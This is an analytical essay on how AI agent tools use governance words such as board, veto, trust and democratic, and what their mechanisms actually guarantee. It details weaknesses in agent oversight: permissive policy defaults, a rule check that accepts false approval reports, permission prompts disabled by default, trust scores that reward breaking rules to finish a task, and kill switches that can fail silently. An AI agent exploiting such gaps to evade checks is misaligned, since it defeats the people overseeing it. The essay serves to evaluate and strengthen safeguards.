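# Governance words in AI developer tools and what they guarantee

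## What governance words promise and what assurance means

Makers of AI developer tools name some safeguards with governance words, which are terms taken from government, company law and social life, commonly board, council, veto, democratic, constitution and trust. These safeguards supervise AI agents, which are language models that act through other software, for example by running commands or editing files. A word used this way is a governance label, and the mechanism is what the software does when the labelled safeguard runs. A difference between label and mechanism matters if developers rely on the label to decide how much an agent may do unwatched.

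AEGIS, a *Governance-First Framework for AI Agent Systems*, is a free Python package with a simulated "boardroom". A developer types in a question, such as whether to email all users about a new feature, and 17 agents with titles like CEO, CFO and Skeptic debate it in six phases. Each agent is a language model with a system prompt, a written instruction that gives it a role. At the end, the software prints a vote count, a confidence figure and the "CEO's final decision".

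### Agents, tool calls and the places for a safeguard

A system is agentic, to a first approximation, if a language model can influence what the system does next. The computer scientist Jade Alglave gives this test in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026), with a passport renewal as the running example. One part of the system fetches the guidance on acceptable photographs, a model proposes the next step, another part fills in the form, and a last one files it. The model only produces text, such as a plan or the choice of a tool, and the surrounding software acts on it. A tool call is the agent's request to that software to carry out one action, such as deploying a new version of a program.

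This division allows safeguards in several places. A developer can write a rule into the prompt. This is easy but weak, because models can disregard their instructions and, as Alglave notes, do not seem to separate them from the other text they read. The surrounding software can restrict what the model sees. It can also inspect each tool call before the action happens. A program that compares proposed actions with written rules, then allows or denies them, is called a policy engine. A person can also approve the call. After the action, someone can review the result or read a log, although a log alone does not prevent anything.

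AEGIS has safeguards in several of these places. Its rule check does not use a language model. If a production deployment has passed its tests but lacks a reviewer's approval, the check returns the verdict "escalate to human". The check relies on values the calling program supplies, so a false report of an approval would satisfy the rule. It also checks only actions that somebody has routed through it.

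### Four words in their home institutions

A company board is a group of people who answer for what they decide. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which covers companies incorporated in that US state, puts a corporation's affairs under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a human being. If enough directors attend, a majority vote of those present normally counts as the board's decision. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director, with or without cause. Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, each director separately owes the company duties, including to exercise independent judgment, use reasonable care and skill, and avoid conflicts of interest. A director who breaches these duties faces legal consequences. According to the Act's official notes, the duties address the risk that a director may put other interests ahead of the company's or be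 negligent.

The law examines how directors made a decision, so they are not liable for every bad outcome. Delaware protects directors who relied in good faith on the company's records and on competent experts, and the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, recommend shielding board members who decided diligently and in good faith. The OECD's principles also have the board monitor management. The board selects the chief executive, replaces that person when necessary, and needs enough members who are independent of management to judge objectively. AEGIS reverses this order by having the CEO agent open the meeting and issue the decision. A prompted model cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and shareholders cannot vote it out. It can offer a second opinion, and a developer could test whether that opinion is independent of the others.

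A veto is the power of one party to stop a decision whatever the others want. The United Nations' *Voting System* page explains that a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. A permanent member's abstention does not block the decision. A US president's veto is weaker, because Congress can override it with a two-thirds vote in each house. Anyone who depends on a veto therefore needs to know who can override it.

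In software, a component has a veto if its refusal stops the tool call every time, regardless of what the other components produce. A reviewing model can only advise if its objection goes into a summary for another model to weigh. Even a true veto is not evidence of good judgment, because a permanent member of the UN Security Council can let a terrible resolution pass. A safeguard with full power to block may still have a high miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

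"Democratic" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry uses the term for making decisions that bind all members of a group, with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. That equality may mean only one vote each, or it may extend to the discussion before the vote. In ordinary political use, the word promises an equal vote to the people whom a decision affects, though who belongs among them is in dispute. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy* entry treats as an open question whether people outside the group may sometimes be entitled to take part. Five models with one vote each satisfy the formal equality, but the developer and the software's users, whom the decision affects, have no vote. Counting the models' votes may still be a sensible way to combine their answers, within the limits set by formal results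 on voting.

In everyday speech, trust is an attitude towards someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, a person who trusts must accept being vulnerable to betrayal and must rely on the other to be competent and willing. Most philosophers therefore count trust as more than reliance. One view in the encyclopedia is that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. On that view, a tool that checks an agent's every move is a substitute for trusting the agent.

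Security engineers use "trusted" in a more neutral sense. Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A security policy is a short statement of how a system protects itself, for instance that two managers must authorise every transaction over $1,000,000. Anderson gives the example of an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat, who is trusted but not trustworthy. A policy engine becomes trusted in this sense as soon as a developer depends on it, however badly it works. A buyer may well read "trusted" as praise, when it means only that the developer is exposed if the engine fails. Anderson expected confusion and deceptive language to increase as the people who control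 a system's design use security mechanisms to gain commercial advantage over its other users.

### Assurance and the strength of a claim

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. It requires a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems set these out in a document called a safety case. Alglave quotes a similar idea from the US standards agency NIST, which considers an entity trustworthy if it has sufficient evidence for its claimed trustworthiness. On her account, only the user can grant trust, so a developer can at most offer justification for it.

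The claim has to be specific enough that it could be false. "A board governs your agents" hardly meets that standard. "No deployment runs until a person has approved it" does, and it is a guarantee because it states what the mechanism will always do. Guarantees hold under conditions, which are easy to leave out. According to the package documentation, nobody can disable AEGIS's critical reviewers "in the default configuration". The project's website, *Your AI agents make decisions. Who governs them?*, makes the same promise without those four words, so its claim is broader and needs more evidence.

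A mechanism can also work perfectly and enforce the wrong policy. Airport screening let the hijackers' knives through on September 11, 2001 because the rules then permitted blades of up to three inches.

Claims about safeguards come in three strengths: proved, measured, and expected but untested. A proved claim follows by logic from a description of the system and covers every case that the description allows. The reference monitor, a component that controls users' access to data, was meant to make this kind of claim possible. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, an older security text, traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force of what kind of computer could guarantee security whatever its users did, even if they were hostile. A proof does not cover anything the description leaves out, such as another route by which an agent can reach a file.

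A measured claim reports how a safeguard performed on a set of trials. Suppose a check stops all 100 dangerous tool calls in a test. A check with a true miss rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.97^100), assuming the calls were independent, so the perfect score doesn't quite rule out that miss rate. An attacker can also choose calls unlike those in the test. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* adds that testers may stop finding flaws because the system is good or because they have reached the limits of their skill and endurance.

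The weakest kind of claim is one that its makers expect to hold but have not tested. On its website, AEGIS says the Skeptic agent detects groupthink but gives no figure for how often it succeeds. The site reports 32 passing software tests, but that count is not a detection rate. The claim may be true, but developers have no measurements for deciding how much to rely on it.

A stronger claim is not necessarily more useful. It may be possible to prove that a blocked call never runs, but the developer most wants to know how many dangerous calls the check will block. When the check depends on a language model's judgment, that number usually has to be measured. A single label on one product can easily cover claims of all three strengths.

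### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on automation distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose definitions later work still uses, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance includes actions such as accepting an output without checking it. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload. A developer who approves every request an agent makes may trust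 the agent, or may just want to finish sooner.

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Applied to behaviour, it is the match between how much people rely on a safeguard and how well it works. People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

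Two more terms from the same review apply well to governance labels. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If every product has a "council", a reader who goes by the word will trust a good one and a useless one about equally. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system. AEGIS puts both a fixed rule check and a debate among prompted models under the heading "governance", but a developer who has seen the rule check work reliably has learned nothing about the debate.

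*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A safeguard's decision to pass or block a tool call is a sort of advice. A developer over-relies by letting a dangerous call run because the safeguard passed it, and under-relies by overriding a correct block or turning off a safeguard that works. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts model-written code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to act differently.

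Raees and Papangelis judge appropriate reliance by whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. High agreement with a system is not enough to show this, because someone who always follows a check that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times, without being able to spot the five errors.

### From label to outcome

A label on a web page doesn't change the software, so it can affect safety only through the people who read it. The label influences what a developer believes about the mechanism, and therefore how much the developer relies on it. That reliance affects what happens when an agent attempts something dangerous.

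Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous calls and the safeguard stops eight. A developer who reads every call that passes catches one of the remaining two, so one gets through. A second developer with the same safeguard takes the word "veto" to mean that reading is unnecessary, so both get through and the harm doubles. If the safeguard had stopped all ten, the second developer would have saved an afternoon of reading with no added harm. Whether heavy reliance is a mistake therefore depends on how well the safeguard works.

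An inaccurate label may not mislead anyone. For example, a developer who has read the source code knows that the "board" is a set of prompts. A misleading label may also cause no harm, if the agent never attempts anything dangerous or works on a disposable copy of the data. Even an accurate label can mislead if a reader takes a real veto as a sign of good judgment.

Each link therefore needs its own evidence. Documentation and code can settle whether a label is accurate, but finding out what developers believe requires asking them. Reliance shows in what they approve, skip or switch off, and harm shows in incident records. Researchers have studied the step from belief to behaviour the longest, but their work concerns autopilots, industrial controllers and AI advice, so applying it to a word like "board" in a software package is an inference. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis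 reviewed, the participants were novices, whereas the readers of these labels are mostly programmers, who can inspect the code.

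## Tools that call a group of models a board, a council or a democracy

AEGIS's boardroom, the web application LLM Council and ruflo's "hive-mind" feature all put one question to several agents and combine the replies. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published LLM Council in November 2025. Ruflo, called claude-flow until February 2026, runs groups of coding agents. These tools have very explicit labels, which makes them useful examples but not evidence of how common such labels are. To judge how far to rely on a group decision, a developer needs to know who the members are, who chose them, how their votes are combined, who makes the final decision, and whether the result is binding.

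### The members and who chooses them

AEGIS's 17 agents are seven executives, eight specialists and a "red team" of two, DevilsAdvocate and Skeptic, whose job is to attack the majority view. The package's developer wrote the roles, and a user can add others, such as an officer for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. AEGIS's documentation shows one model setting for the whole meeting, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default, so the CFO and the CTO are normally the same model with different instructions. The two agents may well raise different considerations because of those instructions, but they share the same training, and a mistake that comes from it is likely to appear in both.

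According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*, LLM Council's default members are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which come from four competing companies. Karpathy picked them, and a user can swap them by editing one line. Gemini 3 is also the "chairman" that writes the final answer, so it has to weigh its own contribution against the other three.

In ruflo, the user can choose the types of worker agent or let the software choose. The source code of an early version of Claude-Flow creates one "queen" and four workers by default: a researcher, a coder, an analyst and a tester. Nobody elects the queen; according to *Ruflo / Claude-Flow Audit* (2026), a code review by the GitHub user roman-rr using eight AI agents, the software generates the queen's name from the current time and then stores a time under "electedAt".

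### From separate answers to one decision

In an AEGIS meeting, the CEO agent first classifies the topic as operational, tactical, strategic or critical and sets the format. The executives, including the CEO agent, give their views, and the specialists add theirs. The red team and other reviewers then challenge the consensus, and an open debate follows. Finally, the CEO agent writes the decision and a list of actions.

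The AEGIS documentation gives no number of votes that would bind the CEO agent to a decision. In its sample output, seven agents approve, two approve conditionally, and none reject or abstain, which accounts for only nine of the 17 agents. These may be the executives and the red team, since the package has nine "default" agents, but the documentation doesn't explain who votes. It also doesn't explain the sample's confidence figure of 0.85, which doesn't match the share of unconditional approvals (seven of nine, or 0.78). A reader could easily take 0.85 as the probability that the decision is right, but the documentation offers no evidence for that.

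LLM Council has a more definite procedure. Each model first answers the user's question separately, and a model that fails to reply drops out. The software then replaces the models' names with labels such as Response A and Response B, and asks every model to rank all the answers, including its own. It averages each answer's rank to show the user which did best. *LLM Council*, a review of the project by the software company VirtusLab, explains the anonymity as a defence against models' tendency to prefer their own output. A model might still recognise its own answer by its style.

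The chairman model then receives the question, the answers and the full text of the rankings, but not the average positions. Its instructions are to write one answer that represents the council's "collective wisdom". A design document for Nous, another developer's software library, outlines code with the same flow. The chairman sees the answers under the models' real names, so the anonymity ends just before it writes the answer the user reads. The rankings still refer to Response A and Response B, and the software doesn't specify which model wrote which response, though the chairman can probably work this out from the order or content of the answers. Nothing in the code prevents the chairman from building on an answer that all four models ranked last.

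Karpathy used the tool to read book chapters but had no vote in its rankings. VentureBeat reports that the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 most and rated Claude lowest, while Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one reader's impression, so it is weak evidence of how often models and people disagree.

In voting theory, a rule is dictatorial if one member's choice settles the result whatever the others want. By that definition, AEGIS's CEO agent and LLM Council's chairman are dictators, though other models advise them. This arrangement seems to be widespread. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing large groups of agents, cites a survey of 52 designs in which 68% used either dictatorial or simple plurality voting. That figure counts the voting rules used, regardless of what the designers called them.

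### A queen with three votes

Ruflo is the only one of these tools that offers a choice of voting rules. *Hive Mind Advanced Skill* (2025), a hive-mind manual by Ruflo's developer ruvnet, lists majority, weighted and Byzantine voting.

The manual describes majority voting as "Simple democratic voting", in which the option with the most votes wins. Strictly, this is a plurality rule, because the winner may have less than half the votes. In the manual's example, the agents choose among three ways of structuring a program. If seven agents split 3–2–2, the winner has 43% of the votes. The software reports the winner's vote percentage as its "confidence", so if every agent voted for the same wrong option, it would report 100% confidence.

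The setup wizard in the early version of Claude-Flow called its weighted voting option "Expertise-weighted voting". Under the rule in the manual, however, the extra weight depends on role. The queen's vote counts three times, even on a question about code, where a coder's vote counts once.

The manual doesn't state how much weight an option needs to win. Suppose there are two options, every agent votes, and an option needs more than half of the total weight. With *n* workers, the total weight is *n* + 3. The queen wins with the support of *k* workers if 3 + *k* > (*n* + 3)/2, which simplifies to *k* > (*n* − 3)/2. An option the queen opposes needs the votes of more than (*n* + 3)/2 workers.

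| Workers | Total weight | Weight needed to win | Workers the queen needs | Workers needed to defeat the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Impossible |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Impossible |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With two workers, the queen decides alone. With three, it has a veto, because the workers can tie with it but cannot outvote it. In the early version's default group of four workers, the queen needs one ally to win, and the workers can outvote it only if all four agree. With eight workers, the queen can win with three of them against the other five.

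If eight workers each voted by coin toss, the queen's preferred option would win about 86% of the time with the extra weight, compared with 64% if every agent had one vote. Real agents don't vote at random, and copies of the same model may agree so often that the extra weight rarely changes the result.

The Byzantine option takes its name from distributed computing, where it describes systems that keep working when some participants fail or send false information. In the manual, it means a decision needs two-thirds of the votes (six out of nine). If the agents can't reach that threshold, ruvnet advises the user to switch to weighted voting "for more decisive results", or to a simple majority.

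Following this advice can reverse a result. Suppose the queen and three workers support a proposal and five workers oppose it. With four votes out of nine, the proposal fails under both the Byzantine rule and an ordinary majority vote. Under weighted voting, the queen's vote counts as three, so the proposal passes by six to five, even though no votes have changed and most agents oppose it. A user who can change the rule after seeing the count has more power than any voter, including the queen.

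### Whether the result binds anything

A vote in software is binding only if a later step depends on it. LLM Council has no such step, because it produces text for a person to read and makes no tool calls that a vote could stop. VirtusLab calls it a "Reasoning Pipeline" to distinguish it from agents that carry out tasks.

An AEGIS meeting returns its decision to the program that requested it, and that program can ignore the decision. The decision can have more force on the code-hosting site GitHub, where an automated job can hold a meeting about each proposed change and post the verdict as a check, like the result of a software test. The example in the AEGIS documentation makes the check fail on a verdict of BLOCK, but a developer can also set it to fail "never". GitHub stops a change after a failed check only if the repository's settings require that check to pass, and the repository's administrator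 can add or remove that requirement.

Ruflo's voting function similarly returns the winning option, its share and the individual votes to the calling program. Ruflo's default handling of permission requests matters more for safety. The hive-mind can start Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally asks the user for permission before certain actions. The help text in the early version of Claude-Flow indicates that the tool turns these requests off unless the user opts out, and roman-rr found the same setting in version 3.5.51. A developer who relies on the hive-mind's vote as a safeguard may therefore have lost the approval step that could actually have stopped a tool call.

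It's also doubtful that the software counted votes as the manual describes. According to roman-rr, version 3.5.51 stored the user's choice of voting rule as text but ran the same code whichever rule the user chose. That code read a file, counted the votes in it and wrote the result back. The function that should have verified the voters' digital signatures approved every signature. If this is right, the two-thirds threshold had no effect in that version, and the program may never have carried out the weighted vote described in the documentation.

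The review has weaknesses. It puts the share of fake tools at 99% in its title and 97% in its table, and AI agents did much of the work. The developers also got a much better overall result when they examined their own running server in May, classing about 195 of 240 tools as real, according to alphasignalai's newsletter article *How Ruflo Turns Claude Code Into a Multi-Agent Platform* (2026). By then they had corrected several misleading outputs. But the criticism of the hive-mind still applied after this check, because the agents' "consensus" still took place inside a single process, with no communication between separate machines. If one process keeps the whole count, a fault in that process can corrupt every vote, which defeats the purpose of a Byzantine protocol.

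Ruflo's own documents are inconsistent about which rules exist. The project's front page, ruvnet's *Ruflo v3*, lists majority, weighted and Byzantine voting, while ruvnet's *hive-mind*, a shorter manual, lists five strategies, none of which is majority or weighted voting. The inconsistency matters to more than a few enthusiasts, because alphasignalai puts the tool's combined downloads under its two names at roughly 52,000 a week, though automated systems can account for many downloads of such packages.

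An on-screen message announcing consensus is weak evidence that a vote took place. *Consensus Builder*, a ready-made prompt for a voting agent, comes with a short script that runs after the agent's task. The script prints "Consensus reached and validated" without checking whether any agents agreed. It then prints that it is recording the decision in a distributed ledger, but it records nothing.

### Familiar names for ensemble methods

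These names are defensible as simple descriptions of a technical design. Machine-learning engineers have long combined several models into what they call an ensemble, to get better results than one model gives. A newcomer can roughly guess from "council" what happens in an ensemble of language models, and "chairman" is easier to remember than "final aggregation step". Few programmers will think Gemini holds a real office because a tool calls it "chairman". VirtusLab describes the design as an "Ensemble Architecture" whose members are likely to make different mistakes.

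Karpathy also promised very little. The repository's description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, calls the project a "simple, local web app" and lists its steps, ending with the chairman's response. Karpathy presented it as a fun Saturday project, written almost entirely by AI, and said he would not support it. VentureBeat found no login, no user roles and no log of who asked what, but did not count these as flaws, given the disclaimer. The defence succeeds for LLM Council itself because the label is playful and the description next to it is accurate.

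People who recommend the idea do not always keep the disclaimer. VirtusLab's article goes on to recommend a council, which began as a weekend experiment for reading books, for medical diagnosis and the analysis of legal contracts. It argues that paying five times as much to cut errors by an order of magnitude is sensible, but it gives no measurement of such a cut.

The defence is also weaker for the other tools. An ensemble helps most when its members make different errors, which seems unlikely when one model plays all 17 roles. The makers of AEGIS and ruflo also promise more than Karpathy did. The AEGIS website describes the product as "Not a toy. Not a demo." On its front page, ruvnet advertises ruflo as "Production-ready". Buyers are entitled to take a label more literally when the product is advertised as finished and ready for businesses.

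### Who votes when AI is "democratic"

"Democratic" is a different case, because it describes people's standing in a decision as well as a procedure. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings that people often confuse. Democratising use means letting more people use AI, democratising development means letting more people help build it, and democratising profits means spreading the money it makes. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about all three. These aims can conflict. For example, letting the public vote on access to a dangerous model would democratise its governance, but the public might vote to let fewer people use it.

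Ruflo and AEGIS are free to use and modify, so they arguably democratise use and development to some degree, but their voting doesn't contribute to this. In ruflo's manual, a "democratic" majority of agents is one in which each agent has one vote. *Consensus Mechanism Pattern*, a documentation page for the agent framework MoFA, similarly describes a procedure that "implements democratic decision-making among agents". The agents evaluate a proposal and vote, and the software checks the result against a threshold. None of the four meanings covers this use of "democratic", since the vote gives no additional person access, money or influence.

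The most careful example of this usage is a research paper, *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 language models ranked one another in what the paper calls a democratic fashion. The models responded to people's descriptions of conflicts with others, a task with no single right answer. All 20 helped write the test, answered it and judged the answers, whereas the common practice is to have one strong model judge the rest.

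The researchers compared the council's ranking with the judgments of human participants. The full council agreed with people more closely than any single model judge did, and its ranking was more robust and separated the models more clearly. These results support using many judges for subjective tasks, and they are more evidence than ruflo, AEGIS or LLM Council offers for its group. But they support the ranking's accuracy, while the word "democracy" usually also implies something about who is entitled to decide. The researchers chose the 20 members. They also sensibly used the human judgments as the standard for checking the council, which gave those judgments more authority than the members' votes.

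In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had people vote on the principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on short statements and let them add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then edited the remaining statements that had broad support into a "constitution", which in this field means a list of principles for training a model.

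The measure of support multiplies the rates of agreement in groups with different opinions. If 60% of each of two groups accept a statement, it scores 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores only 0.27, even though the average is also 60%. The rule therefore protects a minority from statements that only the majority likes, which a simple count of votes would not do.

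The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, so the votes did affect the finished system. Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from the project for its Claude 3 models.

This is much closer to the political meaning of the word, and to what Seger and colleagues call democratic governance. But only US adults took part, and people elsewhere use the models too. The researchers also decided which statements to drop and how to word the rest, and the company remained free to use or ignore the result. "Public consultation with votes" would be a fair description. A product that calls itself democratic because several models voted has a much weaker claim to the word.

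### A separation of powers for agents

AgentCity, by Ruan and Zhang, is designed for agents that belong to different people and do business with one another, so no single developer can set rules for all of them. It divides power into three branches, as many states do. Agents make the laws, ordinary software executes them, and humans adjudicate. Every agent can be traced to a responsible owner.

The laws are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, which is a shared public record. Agents propose and debate rules for a task, then vote by ranking all the options. The voting method is Condorcet-consistent, meaning an option wins if it would beat every other option head-to-head. An agent called the Codifier turns the outcome into code. Humans write a set of foundational contracts that fix rules such as the minimum number of voters, and no agent can change these contracts.

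In AgentCity, the label describes part of the mechanism. A vote produces the program that later actions have to go through, whereas a vote in AEGIS goes into a summary. Access controls on the contracts are supposed to keep each branch out of the others' work. The contracts are public, so a reader can, at least in principle, check both features in the code.

The analogy to a state with separated powers is weaker on accountability. Legislators in such a state answer to voters, while AgentCity's are language models held accountable through their owners, who bear the penalties. Ruan and Zhang expect this to keep the whole group in line with human wishes if most owners are reasonable. Access controls can't guarantee that behaviour, and Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test their prediction.

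Ruan and Zhang write that the design makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible, not merely punishable". This can hold only for violations that the system's checks detect. Fixed "clerk" agents handle identity checks, debate, inspection and the drafting of contracts. The system appoints them at the start, and they can't vote. One clerk, the Codifier, could misstate what the agents agreed, and the contract would then enforce the misstatement. Ruan and Zhang leave to future work both elections for these roles and an analysis of what happens if a clerk turns hostile.

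## Tools that promise trust, veto and enforcement

A council of models mostly produces an opinion for someone to read. Makers of other tools promise control over what agents do, using words like trust, enforcement and kill switch. One of the most ambitious of these tools is the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that Microsoft announced on April 2, 2026. In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's creator, the engineer Imran Siddique, presents seven packages that developers can add to existing agents. He calls the central package a "kernel for AI agents" and writes that another "ensures zero policy violations" during an agent's training.

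### Rules checked before each tool call

The policy engine best fits the word "enforcement", because it decides on each tool call before the tool runs. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, each rule has a condition (for example, that the tool's name is "execute_code"), an action such as allow or deny, and a priority number. The engine checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches. Matching takes no judgment, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. The announcement also mentions a "semantic intent classifier" to catch attempts to hijack an agent's goal. Classifiers make mistakes, so a developer would need to know how often this one misses such attempts.

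Under the toolkit's default strategy, a rule that allows an action overrides a deny rule with a lower priority number. For example, if a policy with priority 50 allows an agent to read files and a company-wide policy with priority 10 blocks everything, the agent can still read files. To make every deny rule a veto, a developer must choose the "deny overrides" strategy, under which any refusal stops the call whatever its priority.

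By default, the engine allows any request that no rule matches, so a policy whose only rule blocks running code permits every other tool. The engine also allows everything if nobody has loaded a policy. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a developer who installs the toolkit but forgets the policy files. The dashboard then shows "governed" although no rules apply. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies anything a rule doesn't explicitly allow.

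Microsoft describes the engine as "fail-closed", meaning that it refuses an action when it cannot reach a decision. The specification applies this to errors during evaluation. Microsoft's *Glossary* also applies it to a missing policy, although the specification requires the engine to allow actions in that case. A developer who learned the term from the glossary would wrongly expect the engine to block actions when a policy is missing.

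### What moves the trust score

The toolkit keeps a trust score from 0 to 1,000 for every agent, which summarises its past behaviour. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), another draft specification, sets a new agent's score at 500, the bottom of the middle tier. The table below lists the five tiers, with typical capabilities from Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* and default rules for contact between agents from Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025).

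| Tier | Score | Typical capabilities | Contact with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900–1,000 | Full access, including production deployments | Full |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Write access, sensitive data | Full |
| Standard | 500–699 | Read access, non-sensitive writes | Restricted |
| Probationary | 300–499 | Read-only, with every action logged | Denied |
| Untrusted | 0–299 | Blocked or sandboxed | Denied |

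In the specification, the score is a weighted average of five components: following policy (25%), security (25%), output quality (20%), efficient use of resources (15%) and working well with other agents (15%). Because strong components can offset weak ones, an agent with the worst possible security record and perfect marks elsewhere would score 750. That score would make it "trusted" and, by the guide's suggestions, a candidate for handling sensitive data.

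The score also falls by two points for every hour without a positive signal. An agent at 800 that sits idle from Friday evening to Monday morning (63 hours) loses 126 points and drops from "trusted" to "standard". By default, misconduct with a severity of 1 takes 100 points from the agent responsible and up to 30 from an agent that often works with it.

The calibration guide describes a different score. It has four components instead of five, starts a registered agent with a verified sponsor at 600, and deducts nothing for the first week of inactivity. A failed task lowers this score more than a policy violation does. The failure takes 100 points off a component that makes up 25% of the total, an overall loss of 25 points, while the violation takes 50 points off a component that makes up 35%, an overall loss of about 18. An agent that broke a rule to finish its work would therefore score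 higher than one that obeyed the rule and failed.

Both documents come from Microsoft, so a developer who sees "trusted, 720" can tell what the number measures only by knowing which formula the software uses.

The developer sets the thresholds that determine what a score permits. For deploying software, the guide suggests a minimum of 800 in regulated industries, 700 in ordinary companies and 500 for internal tools and experiments. With a minimum of 500, an agent that starts at 600 could deploy software on its first day, without any record of behaviour to support its score.

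The specification also has a statistical test for sudden changes in behaviour. It compares an agent's mix of actions over the past hour, *p*, with its mix over a 30-day baseline, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are normally reads and 10% are writes, but in the past hour it did equal numbers of each. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, just above the default alarm threshold of 0.5. A shift to 60% reads gives 0.31, which does not trigger the alarm. The test measures only how much the mix has changed, and a new assignment can change it as much as an attack can.

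Despite its title, the calibration guide gives no rate of misbehaviour for any tier. To calibrate the score so that users can rely on it, someone would have to show how many fewer dangerous actions agents at 900 attempt than agents at 600. Without such data, the tiers are only a way to assign permissions. That can be useful, but "trusted" suggests a prediction that nobody has checked against outcomes.

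### Knowing the sender and predicting its behaviour

The toolkit's cryptographic identities support a much firmer claim than its scores do. Each agent has a private key for signing messages and a public key that others use to check the signatures. To verify agent B, agent A sends it a fresh random number. B signs the number together with its own identifier, and A checks the signature against the public key registered for B. If the check succeeds, whoever replied holds B's private key.

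B can produce valid signatures and still behave badly, for example because it has picked up malicious instructions from a web page or misunderstood its task. Microsoft's *AgentMesh*, the page for the identity and trust package, has the slogan "SSL for AI Agents". SSL is the older name for the technology behind the padlock in a web browser. The comparison is apt for identity, because the padlock confirms which site the browser has reached but not whether that site is honest. It is misleading for the trust score, because SSL has no equivalent.

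*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a proposal for an internet protocol, keeps an agent's behavioural score separate from its verified identity. Microsoft's specification mostly does the same, but it mixes identity and behaviour at one point. An agent with a score of 450 is "probationary" in the ordinary tiers. After an identity check confirms who sent a message, the software raises the sender's conduct label to "standard", because the threshold there is 400 instead of 500. Microsoft explains that the agent has already passed cryptographic verification.

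The specification also links agents only weakly to a responsible person. According to its design principles, accountability "traces to a verified person", and every agent must have a human sponsor. But the required field is an email address, and the software only has to check that it contains an @ sign. The specification only recommends verifying the sponsor, and the field that records verification is "false" by default.

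### Rings, a kill switch and votes

Processors have privilege rings built into the hardware. An operating system's kernel runs in the most privileged ring, and the processor stops ordinary programs from using the kernel's powers. The toolkit borrows the name for four levels, from Ring 0 for administration to Ring 3, the "sandbox". Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) bases an agent's ring on its trust score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusted for circumstances. An agent above 0.60 gets Ring 2 and may take reversible actions. Ring 1, which allows irreversible actions, requires a score above 0.95 and a consensus. Any other agent stays in Ring 3, limited to read-only actions with no network access.

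"Standard" is the name of both a tier and Ring 2, but a new agent whose score of 500 converts to 0.5 would be in the standard tier and the sandbox ring.

In the notes for version 3.6.0, from May 2026, Microsoft's *Releases* describes the privilege rings as "previously stubs" (placeholders for code not yet written) that "now enforce real isolation boundaries". By that account, the rings in the April announcement did not yet enforce those boundaries.

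The glossary defines the kill switch as a mechanism that "immediately halts" an agent. Under the execution specification, it calls a termination function that the developer has registered. If no function is registered, or the function fails or takes longer than five seconds, the software records "terminated = false", and the agent may still be running. Whether or not termination succeeds, the software removes the agent from the kill switch's register. An operator therefore has to check the recorded result after using the switch. The same specification defines a quarantine for misbehaving agents, but notes that the reference version stores the quarantine records without enforcing them.

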